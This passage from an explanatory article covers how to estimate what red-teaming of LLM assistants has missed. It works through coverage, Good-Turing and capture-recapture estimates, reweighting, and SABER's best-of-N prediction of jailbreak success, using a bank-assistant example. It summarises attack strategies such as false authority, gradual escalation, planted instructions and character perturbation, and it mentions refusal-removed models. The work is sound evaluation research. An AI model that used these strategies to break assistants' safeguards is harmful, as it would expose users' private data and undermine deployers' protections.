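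Selection can distort comparisons between benchmarks in the same way. By default, AutoRedClaw keeps only attacks that have already worked on a trial agent, so a high success rate on similar agents is partly a result of that filter. Li and colleagues report that attacks in AutoRedClaw's benchmark that try to plant instructions succeeded against GPT-5.4 64.7% of the time, whereas those in AgentDojo succeeded no more than 1% of the time. They take this as a sign that their benchmark is more useful, and it may be, since a test that every model passes can't distinguish between models.

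### Wrong labels and missing strategies

Measuring coverage requires identifying which strategy each attack used. The instructions given to the generator aren't a reliable guide, because the generator may drop the requested strategy or add another. Damianakis and Psounis had Claude Opus 5.5 label each successful attack three times from its text alone, and counted a technique if at least two of the three labels included it. On 64 sample texts, a single labelling found 87% of the sub-techniques present, and 89% of the sub-techniques it reported were correct. One of the researchers created the answer key by settling disagreements between trial labellings, so a mistake that all of them shared could have gone unnoticed.

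Small labelling errors can have a large effect on coverage, because one wrong label is enough to add a strategy. Suppose the bank has 200 successful attacks, all using false authority, and the labeller calls 2% of such attacks gradual escalation. The chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%,

so coverage will almost certainly appear to be two strategies out of four instead of one. A person can prevent this by reading the attacks behind every strategy that has only a few successes. Damianakis and Psounis took a similar precaution with Claude Haiku 5.5, a target against which each attacker had only four to six successes, by requiring all three labels to agree.

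Missing labels could also make the coverage of the rival methods, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill, look slightly lower than it was. Claude's safety filter blocked 5.2% of the labelling calls, and the researchers excluded attacks left with fewer than two labels. On AgentDojo with Qwen3.6-35B as the target, this removed about 10% of the scenarios that PIMiner had broken and 5% of those that Climbing the Hill had broken.

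A strategy that isn't on the list can't be counted as covered, even if every attack is labeled correctly. Some of PCAP's successful attacks matched none of its strategies, and Morasso and colleagues put them in a category called "No Match". Such attacks are worth reading because several may share an approach that belongs on the list. At the bank, a reviewer might notice callers who state a wrong balance and wait for the assistant to correct them. If the testers added this strategy to the list but decided that those accidental examples weren't a proper test of it, coverage would fall from four out of four to four out of five.

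Lists also tend to treat strategies as separate, although attackers combine them. Damianakis and Psounis note that the typical hand-written injection in an earlier collection used three techniques from two classes. AutoPI generates injections for one sub-technique at a time. Its 34 techniques form 561 possible pairs, so covering 31 techniques one by one leaves most combinations untested. In the bank example, the ex-partner could claim to be the account holder, say he is about to miss a flight, and work up to asking for the balance in small steps. The bank's grid has no cell for that call because it allows only one strategy per test.

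## Estimating what has not been found

The bank can run all 120 combinations of its personas, scenarios and strategies, report 100% coverage and still miss a serious failure. Suppose a man who shares an account with his former wife asks where the bank sent her replacement card, and the assistant gives him her new address. Replacement cards aren't among the bank's five scenarios, so none of the 120 tests would reveal this.

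Coverage is the share of the testers' list that has been tested, so even a perfect score gives no information about anything missing from the list. Böhme (2018) argues in *STADS* that tests can run every branch of a program without an error and still give no degree of confidence that the program is correct. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) warns that systems optimised for anticipated risks often remain vulnerable to unanticipated ones.

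Testers can use how often they have seen each known failure to estimate how likely the next test is to reveal a new one. A new failure is unlikely if nearly all the known ones have turned up many times, but there are probably more to come if most have turned up only once.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed this estimate while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Turing wanted to know how likely the next message was to use a codebook entry they had already seen.

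For the bank, a failure type is a class of failures that the testers count as one finding, such as revealing a balance to a caller who can answer the security question. If f₁ is the number of failure types seen exactly once in n conversations, then

chance that the next conversation shows a new failure type ≈ f₁ / n.

Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, gives a short derivation:

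1. Remove one of the n conversations and treat it as the next test after the other n − 1.
2. Its failure type is new only if none of the other conversations shows it, which means that it occurs exactly once in the full set.
3. Do the same with every conversation. The f₁ conversations with a one-off failure type count as discoveries and the rest don't, so the share of discoveries is f₁ / n.

Each step uses a sample of n − 1 conversations instead of n, so on average the estimate is too high by at most 1/n.

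Suppose the bank runs 1,000 random conversations and finds 12 failure types once each, four types twice each and several others more often. The estimated chance that the next conversation reveals a new type is 12/1,000, or 1.2%, so the testers can expect to run about 83 more conversations to find one.

The assistant's overall failure rate may be much higher than 1.2%, because it includes failures of known types. The estimate also doesn't give the number of undiscovered types, since one type with a 1.2% chance of appearing and 120 types with a 0.01% chance each would give the same total. Ecologists estimate a minimum for this number with the Chao1 formula, which uses f₂, the number of types seen exactly twice:

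undiscovered types ≥ about f₁² / (2f₂) = 144/8 = 18.

This is only a minimum because any number of extremely rare types could exist without affecting the counts.

The Fuzzing Book tests the Good-Turing estimate on 2,000 simulated codebook entries. Of these, 802 appeared exactly once, which gives an estimated 40.1% chance that the next entry is new. In 1,000 further draws, 41.2% were new.

The bank's estimate is less certain because it depends on only 12 types. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error bound that holds for any distribution. With 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, that bound is 16 percentage points in either direction, far too wide to be useful here. A common approximation for the standard error, √(f₁ + 2f₂) / n, gives about 0.45 percentage points, so a rough 95% range is 0.3% to 2.1%.

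If the bank produced no failures, f₁ and the estimate would both be zero, which is too optimistic because the tests could have missed a rare harm. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a harm that occurs in 1% of tests has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 299 tests. By the same calculation, a harm that occurs once in 100,000 tests would need about 300,000 tests to have the same chance of appearing.

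### From ecology to software testing

Ecologists use the Good-Turing estimator to estimate the chance that the next insect they collect belongs to a species they haven't yet seen. Böhme's STADS ("Software Testing as Species Discovery") applies it to fuzzing, which tests software with huge numbers of generated inputs.

| Ecology | Fuzzing | Testing the bank's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| An insect | An input | A conversation |
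| Its species | The path the input takes through the program, and whether the program crashes | The failure type |
| All the insects in the forest | All inputs the fuzzer can generate | All conversations the testers' software can generate |

In one example, Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL on a widely used image-processing library.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tested | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
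| Paths taken by exactly one input | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected inputs before the next new path | 142,000 | 1.3 million |
| Estimated share of all paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The time since the last discovery would have been misleading. It fell from 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark to 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark, even though new paths had become much rarer.

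The library never crashed. A first crash would count as a new species, so the chance that the next input causes a crash is at most the chance that it reveals any new species. The bank could use the same idea to get an estimate above zero when it has seen no failures, by classifying everything the assistant does, including harmless behaviour. If 25 kinds of behaviour appeared exactly once each in 1,000 conversations, the chance that the next conversation shows a new kind of failure would be at most about 2.5%, subject to the same uncertainty as before.

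Böhme evaluated the estimates on six programs, using a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing, and found that they became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. But the estimates apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. If the bank's software never generates a conversation about a replacement card, neither the Good-Turing estimate nor the coverage figure will reflect the leaked address. The judge must also check for failures of any kind, because a judge that checks only for leaked balances would pass a conversation that leaks an address.

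### A bound for users

A fuzzer's chance of finding a defect depends on how it generates inputs, which may have little to do with how people use the software. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) therefore applies the same formula to a sample of users, where n is the number of user encounters in a trial and f₁ is the number of defects that came up exactly once. The result estimates the chance that the next user meets a defect that the trial missed. This estimate is more useful than the number of remaining defects for deciding whether to release a product, since ten defects in an obscure menu may affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen.

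They call the estimate an upper bound, but it is one only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true chance averaged 27.7%. But the estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of samples, rising to 57% with 50 encounters. A bank that needs a dependable limit should add a margin for sampling error.

One defect can hide another. A customer who can't sign in, for example, never reaches a faulty transfer page. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that users can't reach the hidden defect without first encountering the one in front of it, so an undiscovered defect and everything hidden behind it affect no more users than the undiscovered defect does alone. But if the bank fixes a defect it already knows about, customers can reach whatever was behind it, and the bank needs a new sample.

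The method has had only synthetic tests so far. It needs records of how many users encountered each defect. Ordinary bug reports don't provide this because most people don't file them, and data from simulated customers can't replace these records. The bank could get them from a limited trial with real customers, if someone checked the conversations for failures. If eight failure types appeared once each in 2,000 conversations, the estimate would be 8/2,000, or 0.4%.

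### Applications to language models

Researchers have used these methods on language models, but mostly to study the models' knowledge or outputs. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many mathematical theorems a model could name. Its method, KnowSum, prompts the model for 20 theorems 30,000 times, checks the answers against sources such as Wikipedia, and merges different names for the same theorem. It then uses a smoothed Good-Turing estimate to predict how many more theorems would appear in a sample 100 times as large.

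GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o named 702, but GPT-4o had the higher estimated total, 1,189 compared with 1,064. Ecologists usually avoid extrapolating beyond twice the original sample, so these totals are much less certain than a prediction for the next few answers.

*Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) estimates how many different meanings a model's answers to one question could have, to detect made-up answers. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) gives an example where a model answers the same question only 15 times.

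No published study appears to have used the Good-Turing estimate for undiscovered failure types in red-teaming. Wei and colleagues, for instance, report how quickly their search finds vulnerabilities, how severe these are and how much they differ from known attacks, but don't estimate how many it missed. The bank could still calculate the estimate, which requires only the number of times each failure type occurred. The result is meaningful only if the tests are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the failure types are stable, and the test users resemble real ones.

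### Independent tests

The searches that find the most attacks usually break the assumption of independence, because they build new attacks from earlier successes. Suppose the bank follows up each of its 12 one-off failures with a slightly reworded test, and every reworded test fails in the same way as the original. All 12 types have now appeared twice, so the estimate falls from 1.2% to zero, although the testers have explored nothing new. A filter that removes near-duplicates can raise the estimate instead, because if it leaves one example of each type, every type looks like a one-off.

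AFL also adapts to its discoveries, and Böhme found that this distorted the estimates most in the first few hours. Ten minutes into the run on the image library, the inputs had reached 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. The distortion shrank as discoveries became less frequent, but an attack search that is still improving may never reach that stage.

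*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) suggests developing corrections like those ecologists use when they search more thoroughly near places where they have already found something. One of these, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, weights each observation by one divided by its probability of entering the sample. To use it, the bank would need to know how likely its search was to produce each conversation, which is difficult when a language model writes the attacks. A simpler solution is to run an adaptive search to find failures and a separate random sample to estimate what remains.

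Even a random sample may contain related tests. If the bank creates 50 personas and runs 20 conversations with each, a failure specific to one persona may appear several times or not at all. Few failure types may then appear only once, even if many persona-specific failures remain undiscovered. The bank can instead count the types that appeared with only one persona, however often. If there are 15, the next persona will reveal an average of about 15/50, or 0.3, new types.

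Dependence also affects capture-recapture, which estimates what two searches missed from the overlap between them. If one red team finds 20 failure types, another finds 15 and they have ten in common, the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together, the two teams have found 25 of an estimated 30 types of failure, so about five remain. If both teams had used the same model to write their personas, they might have found 14 types in common. They would then have found 21 types in total, and the estimate would also be about 21. No types would appear to remain, even though both teams may have missed the same ones.

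In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions of AI agents were missing from their logs. Two of the logs tended to lose records in the same outages. When he used only those two, the 95% confidence interval contained the true number in just 10 of 277 runs. Adding a record of what the actions had changed raised this to 269. In separate simulations, violating some of the method's assumptions made the interval wrong most of the time without making it noticeably wider, so the error could not be detected from the result. The bank's second red team should therefore use different methods and a different generating model from the first.

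### Stable failure types

Testers decide which failures count as the same type, which can change the estimate without any new tests. Suppose six of the bank's 12 one-off types are balances leaked to callers who each gave a different false identity, such as a solicitor or a police officer. If the testers merge them into one type seen six times, six one-off types remain and the estimate falls from 1.2% to 0.6%. If they instead split a type seen 30 times into 30 types because the callers used different words, the estimate rises from 1.2% to 4.2%.

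Li, Xin and colleagues changed their definition of a theorem in a similar way. When they counted only results with "theorem" in the name, GPT-4o had listed an estimated 59% of those it could name. When they also counted lemmas, laws, formulas and other results, the estimate fell to 40%.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measured how much of a system's use falls into situations with too few examples in its data. They divided one set of movement-sensor data into 14 activities, then into 44 combinations of activity and sensor angle, then into 78 combinations that also included intensity. The share of use in poorly covered situations rose with each finer division.

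The bank's developers should therefore write the rule for merging failures before they look at the results. A practical rule is to treat two failures as the same type if one fix would prevent both. Engineers may disagree about what a fix would prevent, so the developers should also report the estimate under a broader and a narrower rule.

As with coverage, a few judging errors can distort the estimate. If the judge wrongly flags five of the 1,000 conversations, each for a different reason, the estimate rises from 1.2% to 1.7%. A person should therefore read the conversation behind each type that appears only once.

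### Reweighting to real use

The Good-Turing estimate applies to the mix of users in the tests, which may differ from the mix in real use. Suppose the bank splits its 1,000 conversations equally among the four customer types to cover its whole range of customers. It can then reweight the results by multiplying each type's result by that type's share of real conversations and adding the products.

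| Type of customer | Share of real conversations | Tests | Failures | Failure rate | Failure types seen once | Chance of a new type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable with the app | 60% | 250 | 5 | 2% | 1 | 0.4% |
| Prefers to phone | 30% | 250 | 10 | 4% | 2 | 0.8% |
| Manages someone else's account | 9.5% | 250 | 50 | 20% | 3 | 1.2% |
| Acting on a scammer's instructions | 0.5% | 250 | 150 | 60% | 6 | 2.4% |
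| All tests, unweighted | | 1,000 | 215 | 21.5% | 12 | 1.2% |
| Reweighted to real use | 100% | | | 4.6% | | 0.6% |

The reweighted failure rate is

(0.60 × 2%) + (0.30 × 4%) + (0.095 × 20%) + (0.005 × 60%) = 4.6%.

The reweighted rate is less than a quarter of the unweighted rate, because the tests included far more scam victims than the bank meets in practice. Reweighting also halves the chance of a new failure type, to 0.6%, but this figure could easily change. Only one of the 12 failure types seen just once came from app users, and a second would raise the chance to more than 0.8%.

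As with the persona sets, reweighting can't make up for a missing group. Suppose the bank never tested customers who manage someone else's account. The other three groups contribute 2.7 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The missing group could add from 0 to 9.5 points, so the true rate could be from 2.7% to 12.2%. If the bank rescaled the other three groups to make up 100%, it would get 3.0%, but this assumes that the missing customers have the same failure rate as the other three groups combined, when their actual rate is 20%.

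The bank can calculate this range only because it knows how large the missing group is. If nobody has thought of a group, its share is unknown too. The same problem arises within a group, for example if all the simulated carers are daughters with a power of attorney.

A failure rate also gives every failure the same weight, however serious it is. Pal and colleagues propose multiplying each situation's probability by a measure of its consequences. If a failure with a scam victim does 100 times as much harm as any other, failures with scam victims account for about 87% of the expected harm in this example, although scam victims make up only 0.5% of conversations.

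### Repeated attempts and SABER

Reweighting by ordinary use is of little help in estimating how often attackers will succeed, because they can repeat a request until it works. SABER, a method from Microsoft Research and the University of Rochester, predicts how many requests on a fixed list would succeed at least once if an attacker kept trying each one.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that each harmful request i has its own chance of success, θᵢ. The chance that it fails N times in a row is (1 − θᵢ)ᴺ. Some requests work often and others hardly ever, so SABER describes the spread of these chances with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. It works in three steps:

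1. Testers try each request n times and record the number of successes.
2. The software finds the beta distribution that best explains those counts.
3. It uses α to predict the share of requests that would succeed at least once in N attempts:

success rate at N ≈ 1 − (1 − success rate at n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose testers use the bank to try 100 forbidden requests 100 times each, and 40 of the requests succeed at least once. If α is 0.3, the predicted share that succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts each is 1 − 0.6 × 0.1^0.3, or about 70%.

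Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 requests from HarmBench, using three attack methods, two targets and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that assumes each request's observed success rate is its true one. The simpler method predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed, so it usually predicts too few successes.

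The experiment also showed that the best attack depends on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, a method that randomly changes letters and capitalization had a lower success rate than a trained attacker on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth.

A single beta distribution doesn't always fit. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tested requests that succeeded on either nearly every attempt or hardly any, and many never succeeded in 100 attempts. To use the beta model, the researchers had to add a group of requests with no chance of success. The difference between an impossible request and a very unlikely one matters little after 100 attempts but a lot after a million. Feng and colleagues also caution that the fitted values apply only to the chosen requests, attacker, target and judge.

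Other methods estimate the rate of one known failure. Pernice and Aranguri mixed the outputs of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version whose tendency to refuse had been removed. They measured how often the mixtures complied with a harmful request, then extrapolated to the original model. This took up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary testing to identify requests that the original would rarely comply with. The method requires a less safe version of the target, which a bank renting a model is unlikely to have.

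With 1,000 conversations, the bank could run 1,000 different tests once each or ten tests 100 times each. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) calls the first approach breadth-oriented and the second depth-oriented. A Good-Turing estimate uses counts from different tests drawn at random, while SABER uses counts from repeated tests. If none of the ten repeated tests involves a replacement card, SABER can accurately predict what a persistent attacker would achieve with those ten requests, but the bank still won't learn that its assistant gives out a former wife's new address.
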